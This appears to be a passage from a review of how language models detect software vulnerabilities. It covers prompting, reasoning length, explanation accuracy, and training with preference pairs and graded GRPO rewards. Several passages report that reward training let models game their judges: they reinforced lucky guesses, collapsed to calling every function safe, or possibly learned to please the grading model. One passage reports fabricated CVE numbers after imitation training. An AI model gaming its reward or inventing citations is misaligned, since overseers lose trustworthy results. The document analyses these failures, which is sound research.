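
Ding and colleagues (2024) found that having GPT-4 write out its reasoning raised its net score on PrimeVul by only about one point. Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more detail. Walker wrote the article for ZeroPath, which sells vulnerability detection tools, and its conclusion that models work best inside larger systems suits the company's business.

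Opus judged each function in PrimeVul's 435 test pairs separately. It had to list every flaw it found rather than give a yes-or-no verdict, and an empty list counted as "not vulnerable". The first prompt asked only for the list. The second also asked for brief evidence, and the third for extensive, structured evidence. The fourth was like the third, but Opus also had to submit its findings to a second agent and revise or drop them in response. Walker ran each prompt three times and reported the median.

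| Prompt | Pair-correct | Vulnerable functions flagged | Patched functions flagged | Net score | Known flaw named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No justification | 13.6% | 63.4% | 52.4% | +11.0 points | 27.1% |
| Limited justification | 19.3% | 52.2% | 36.6% | +15.6 points | 25.1% |
| Extensive justification | 20.1% | 54.6% | 37.7% | +16.9 points | 27.6% |
| Extensive, with a verifying agent | 23.2% | 57.2% | 43.2% | +14.0 points | 28.5% |

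Each net score is the difference between the two flag rates. The last column gives the share of pairs in which Opus named the documented flaw only in the vulnerable version. Opus itself judged whether it had named the documented flaw, with access to the CVE record and the fix. Walker reviewed 52 of these judgments and found that an expert would have agreed with 51.

Asking Opus for evidence made it report fewer flaws but did not help it find more of the known ones. When asked for extensive justification, it flagged 37.7% of patched functions, down from 52.4%, and still named about 27% of the known flaws. Even asking for brief evidence gave most of the benefit. Accuracy rose from about 55.5% to 58.5%.

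Many of the remaining findings were probably wrong. In 16% to 27% of pairs, depending on the prompt, Opus reported something in the patched function that it had not reported in the vulnerable one. A repair can introduce a new flaw, but Walker doubts that one in four does. Walker also calculated a stricter pair-correct rate, which requires every finding in the vulnerable function to concern the documented flaw. With extensive justification, the stricter rate was 15.4%, compared with 20.1% without that requirement.

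The verdicts also changed from run to run. With extensive justification, Opus got 117 pairs right in at least one of the three runs but only 64 in all three. The overall rate stayed between 19.4% and 22.6%, so a single run gives a fair estimate of the model's score, but its verdict on any particular function is unreliable.

Walker compares these results with GPT-4's pair-correct rate of 12.94%. The comparison is rough, partly because GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts. The improvement appears larger by net score than by pair-correct rate, with net scores rising from 4.6 points for GPT-4 to 16.9 for Opus with extensive justification.

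Opus 4.6's net score of 16.9 points was also higher than that of the newer Opus 4.8, which scored 5 points on 200 PrimeVul pairs in Cichoń and Dmitruk's test. The gap is too large to be chance alone. One possible reason is that Opus 4.8 had to give its verdict first, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

Walker also argues that Opus outperforms at least some human review, because the project's reviewers had missed every flaw in the test. But PrimeVul leaves out the flaws that reviewers caught before publication, so it cannot show whether a model or a reviewer finds more.

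Asking for step-by-step analysis seems to help weaker models most. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared a step-by-step prompt with a simple request to identify and explain any vulnerability. They counted a correctly flagged function as an error if the model's explanation was wrong. The step-by-step prompt raised the accuracy of Llama3.1-Nemo-8B from 33.3% to 48.7%, that of Qwen3-8B from 53.5% to 59.7%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 69.3% to 70.2%. The test set had only 114 functions, so the gains for Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could be due to chance.

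### Letting the model reason for longer

A reasoning model writes a long analysis before it answers, even if the prompt doesn't ask for one. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* tested whether longer analyses are better, using 150 of CORRECT's pairs from three broad categories of weakness. The models tested included OpenAI's o3-mini, which has low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort.

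o3-mini averaged a little over 1,000 reasoning tokens at the medium setting and more than 5,000 at the high setting. The increase raised accuracy by less than five points. The relationship between reasoning length and accuracy was close to a power law, in which each further gain in accuracy requires several times as much reasoning as the one before.

The researchers also forced a smaller model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Its analyses normally ran to about 1,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by up to three points as they approached 2,000 tokens, then fell, eventually below its starting level. Beyond 4,000 tokens, the model often repeated itself endlessly.

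The loss came from recall, which fell by about 10% with extended reasoning, according to the paper. As the model kept re-examining its answer, it reported fewer of the real flaws. This experiment is a poor guide to how reasoning models perform at their normal length, because a model that has learned when to stop may behave differently from one that a researcher prevents from stopping.

Longer reasoning also changes the kind of mistake a model makes. The researchers reviewed 37 false alarms by hand, 16 from the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 and 21 from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 overlooked the repair in six of its false alarms, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in two. But in six other cases, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right conclusion partway through and then reversed it, which DeepSeek-V3 never did.

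Results from models with and without built-in reasoning are mixed. With Lu and colleagues' simple prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B reached 64.9% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for the ordinary version. The two versions of Llama3.1-Nemo-8B scored 34.2% and 33.3%. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's comparison, DeepSeek-R1's net score was ten points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2's, but those models differ in more than how long they reason.

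### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

A written analysis is useful to a developer only if it describes the real flaw. SecLLMHolmes, which supplied 33 of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, was an early benchmark that tried to check this. According to *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, it pioneered comparing models' explanations with human-written ones, but this was too slow to do on a large scale. GPT-4 was right about both the vulnerable and the patched version in two of the benchmark's 15 real-world cases (13%).

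Lu and colleagues checked models' explanations on a larger scale, using GPT-5 as the judge. They gave ten models 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, together with callers, callees, type definitions and global variables. The models gave wrong explanations for 36.4% of their correct verdicts. The strongest models, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, had F1 scores above 60% when only the verdict counted and below 50% when the explanation also had to be right. Llama-3.1-8B fell below 10%.

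Few models could correctly analyse both the vulnerable and the patched version in a pair, and even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 did so in fewer than 30% of pairs. Telling the models which CWE to look for raised these rates, so part of the difficulty is deciding what to examine. A detector in real use would have to check for many CWEs in turn, and each check could raise a false alarm.

Two of the researchers read 200 of the explanations that GPT-5 had rejected, 20 from each model, and sorted the errors into 12 types. In one type, the model cites evidence for its conclusion and ignores evidence against it. For example, an answer might report an overflow in the patched `read_name` because `memcpy` copies `len` bytes, without considering the check two lines above. In another, the model attributes the vulnerability to a superficial feature, such as the presence of `memcpy` itself. GPT-5 then classified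 the remaining errors into the same types. Most of these came from misreading what the code does or drawing a wrong inference from it. Invented variables and functions were less common.

The models also explained flaws less accurately when programs were rewritten without changing their behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this by applying 26 kinds of edit to 100 pairs of programs from Juliet, the artificial test suite, leaving the lines responsible for each flaw untouched. The table gives the F1 of four reasoning models when a detection counted only if its explanation was correct.

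| Model | Original programs | Rewritten programs |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Grok 4 | 69.2% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 22.9% |

After the Juliet programs were rewritten, F1 dropped by an average of 26.7 points across all ten models, or 14.5 when the prompt named the CWE. A model that followed the logic of the program should have lost little. Juliet has been public for years, so some models may have recognised the original programs from their training data, and the rewriting would have removed that advantage too. Either way, the scores on the original programs overstated how well these models could analyse unfamiliar code.

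### Training on good and bad explanations

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model correct analyses to imitate, but it never shows the model what a bad one looks like. Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R2Vul*, used pairs of good and bad analyses instead. Their method has three steps:

1. A large teacher model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, receives a function with its true label. If the function is vulnerable, the prompt also contains its CWE and CVE description. The teacher writes an analysis that supports the label.
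2. The teacher receives the same function with the opposite label and writes an analysis that supports that one.
3. A small student model, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, trains on both. The training makes the first analysis more probable and the second less so.

For the original `read_name`, the preferred analysis would explain the missing bounds check, and the rejected one would argue that the function is safe. Weyssow and colleagues call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but the feedback is fixed before training starts and depends only on which label the teacher had to defend. The procedure does not check whether the student's own explanation identifies the root cause.

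The teacher's prompt also includes information that the student cannot infer from the code. In one of the paper's examples, a Python function writes sensitive data to a log file. The teacher's analysis correctly identifies the logging statements, but it also cites CVE-2023-1786, a number it could get only from the prompt. A student that imitates such analyses may learn to produce CVE numbers whether or not they apply.

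*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) found this problem when comparing two ways of preparing analyses for Qwen3-4B to imitate. In the first, the teacher model saw the answer, much as in R2Vul. In the second, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, saw only the code and wrote eight analyses of each function, and a judge model discarded those that missed the real flaw. Qwen3-4B's pair-correct rate was three times as high after training on the second set as on the first. After training on the first set, it made up CVE numbers and types of flaw unrelated to the code.

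### Rewarding the right root cause

Li and colleagues went on to train the model with reinforcement learning on its own answers, using a method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each function, the model writes a group of answers. A judge gives each answer a reward *r*, and the training algorithm converts it into an advantage:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

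The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the model writes eight analyses of `read_name`, and two identify the missing bounds check. Those two receive a reward of +1 and the other six −1. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so the two correct analyses have an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that function.

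The outcome depends on what the judge rewards. Li and colleagues compared four possibilities.

| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Detection | The correct label, "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" |
| Prediction | The correct CWE, or one directly above or below it in the CWE hierarchy |
| Reasoning | An explanation whose root cause matches the CVE description, commit message and patch |
| Specification | A graded score for the type of flaw, its location and the quality of the explanation |

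Rewarding only the label or the CWE can make the model worse. *VULPO*, by the same three researchers and a fourth, tested each reward on Qwen3-4B, and both trained versions scored lower than the original model. With the label reward, the judge also rewarded lucky guesses, so training strengthened the faulty reasoning behind them.

The CWE reward had a more extreme effect, and the model learned to call every function safe. The formula for the advantage helps to explain why. A small model rarely names the right CWE, so on most vulnerable functions all its answers earn −1, which gives each an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. On patched functions some answers say "safe" and earn +1, so nearly everything the model learns pushes it towards that answer.

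For this reason, VULPO grades the explanation. The judge receives the model's answer along with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch, and works through the following steps:

1. It checks whether the answer identifies the documented flaw in the vulnerable version, or recognises its absence in the patched one. If not, this part scores −1 and the judge stops.
2. If the answer is right, this part scores +1. The judge then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for locating the relevant code and the same for explaining the cause.
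3. The three scores count for 40%, 20% and 40% of the total.

An analysis of `read_name` would earn the maximum score of 1 if it identified the overflow, the `memcpy` line and the cause, which is that nothing limits `len`. It would earn 0.8 if it identified the overflow and the line but gave only a partly correct cause, and −0.4 if it attributed the flaw to `register_user` instead.

VULPO also multiplies the advantages on vulnerable functions by a weight greater than one, so the model cannot do well by favouring the answer "safe". Another weight gives more influence to functions that the model gets right in only a few of its answers.

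This training works only if the model sometimes gets the answer right, and an untrained 4-billion-parameter model seldom produces an answer worth rewarding. Both papers therefore start with a short period of imitation. Too much imitation is also harmful, because the model's answers become so similar that comparing them within each group provides little information.

### What the trained models can do

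VULPO's 4-billion-parameter model reached a pair-correct rate of 22.60%, about three times the rate of Qwen3-4B before training. The paper describes this as competitive with DeepSeek-V3.1, which is about 150 times larger. It also reports that VULPO outperformed existing specialised detectors in a comparison that included R2Vul and VulnLLM-R, another language model trained to reason about vulnerabilities. The test set consisted of 1,970 functions from the PrimeVul and SecVulEval datasets, all newer than the training functions and accompanied by surrounding code.

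These rates are not comparable with ordinary PrimeVul scores, because VULPO's test checks explanations and does not penalize unrelated flags on patched functions, much like CORRECT. Li and colleagues, who score patched functions in the same way, acknowledge that this method gives an upper limit on precision. VULPO's F1 of 40.09% and its pair-correct rate together imply that it still named the right flaw in less than half the vulnerable functions.

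Another reason for doubt is that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the rewards in training and graded the final test, so VULPO may partly have learned to write what that model accepts. To check for this, the VULPO paper compares gpt-oss-120b's decisions with those of other judges.

In DAGVul, Lu and colleagues trained models to lay out their analysis as a graph. For `read_name`, the graph would start from the facts that `name` holds 32 bytes, `len` comes from the caller, and `memcpy` copies `len` bytes. The model would infer from these facts that nothing keeps `len` within 32 bytes. The graph would end in either a confirmed flaw or a proof that the path is safe. Each step has to cite the steps it depends on.

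DAGVul also begins with imitation, then uses GRPO with a two-part reward. A simple program checks that every chain of steps starting from a fact reaches a conclusion, and a judge model, DeepSeek-R1, checks that the conclusion matches the known answer. The program can be exact because it examines only the form of the graph, but this means it can accept a complete chain whose reasoning is wrong.

The table gives results on 114 functions from SVEN, the small hand-checked dataset. As before, a flag on a vulnerable function counts only if the explanation is correct.

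| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, step-by-step prompt | 59.7% | 57.1% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation of graphs only | 67.5% | 72.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, full DAGVul training | 76.1% | 91.7% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, step-by-step prompt | 70.2% | 69.5% | 71.9% |

Reinforcement learning after imitation training raised accuracy by nearly nine points, almost entirely by reducing false alarms. False alarms fell from 12 to 3, while the number of flaws found rose from 32 to 33. Justification also reduced false alarms for Opus 4.6 but did not help it find more of the known flaws.

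An accuracy of 76.1% is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the test had only 114 functions, so the margin of error is about eight points either way. The test is also easier than PrimeVul in one respect, because it covers only nine common types of weakness. Lu and colleagues removed training functions that shared a commit with a test function, but they say they do not know how well the method works on types of weakness missing from its training data.

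Weyssow and colleagues report that R2Vul detected up to 95% of the vulnerabilities in an external test set with manually checked labels. This figure is recall, and the paper also reports a high F1, but R2Vul could achieve both scores while flagging a large share of the code as vulnerable.

Results from outside these research groups are much less favourable. Cichoń and Dmitruk's comparison included seven open models tuned for security work, whose net scores ranged from −3 to +4 points. By that measure, security tuning did not produce a model that reliably distinguishes vulnerable functions from patched ones. The best general models of similar openness scored above 20.

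The scores of some of the seven security-tuned models may understate their ability. A model trained to write its own style of report may not state the verdict where Cichoń and Dmitruk's program searches for it, as happened with Ministral 3 8B. The models also received a single function without its surrounding code, whereas VULPO trains on functions with their callees and type definitions. Still, "tuned for security" covers many kinds of training, and general knowledge of security differs from practice in explaining why one version of a function is vulnerable and another is not.

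### Models that check one another

If a model's verdict changes between runs, a second opinion might catch some of its mistakes. The last two rows of Walker's results test this directly by comparing the same prompt with and without a verifying agent. Adding the agent raised the pair-correct rate from 20.1% to 23.2%. Walker calls this the best-performing approach but also the least stable.

The flag rates suggest otherwise. With the verifying agent, Opus flagged slightly more vulnerable functions and considerably more patched ones, so the net score fell from 16.9 to 14.0 points. For the two figures to be consistent, the reversed rate must also have risen, from about 3% to about 9%. Opus therefore gave the two functions in a pair different verdicts more often, both correctly and in reverse. The three-point drop could be chance, but the results provide no evidence that the agent made Opus better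 at distinguishing vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

The verifying agent also made the verdicts less stable. Across three runs with the agent, Opus got 175 pairs right at least once but only 49 every time. Without it, Opus got 117 right at least once and 64 every time. The agent adds a second set of variable judgements to the first. An instance of the same model is also likely to make the same error on the same code, in which case it will approve the wrong verdict.

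*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* compared forced reasoning with majority voting, a simpler way to use several answers, on the same 14-billion-parameter model. Voting took the majority answer from three, five or eight separate analyses. Accuracy generally improved with more analyses, except on flaws caused by unsafe handling of input. Recall held steady or improved, whereas forcing a single analysis to continue had lowered it. Voting reduces the effect of random errors, and no single analysis gets long enough for the model to abandon a correct answer.

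But a vote only helps when the right answer is the most common one. In *VULPO*, the trained model got 53.91% of pairs right in at least one of eight attempts, but 22.60% in an average attempt. Many of those pairs must have been right in only one or two attempts, so a vote would have discarded the correct answer. To use those attempts, a system needs a way to recognise the right analysis when most of the others reach a different answer.

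More elaborate systems give each agent a different role. One such system, AEGIS by Fang and colleagues, had a net score about three points lower on PrimeVul's pairs than Opus 4.6 did alone with extensive justification. The two tests used different models and asked for different kinds of answer, so the comparison doesn't show that AEGIS's agents add nothing. A test that ran the same model alone, with as many tokens as all the agents combined, would show their contribution more clearly.

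A checker is more likely to help if it has evidence that the first model lacked, and a second model that only rereads the same function has no new evidence. Walker suggests checking a model's account of how data flows through the program against the actual code, and Zhang and Chen's agent went further by running the program.
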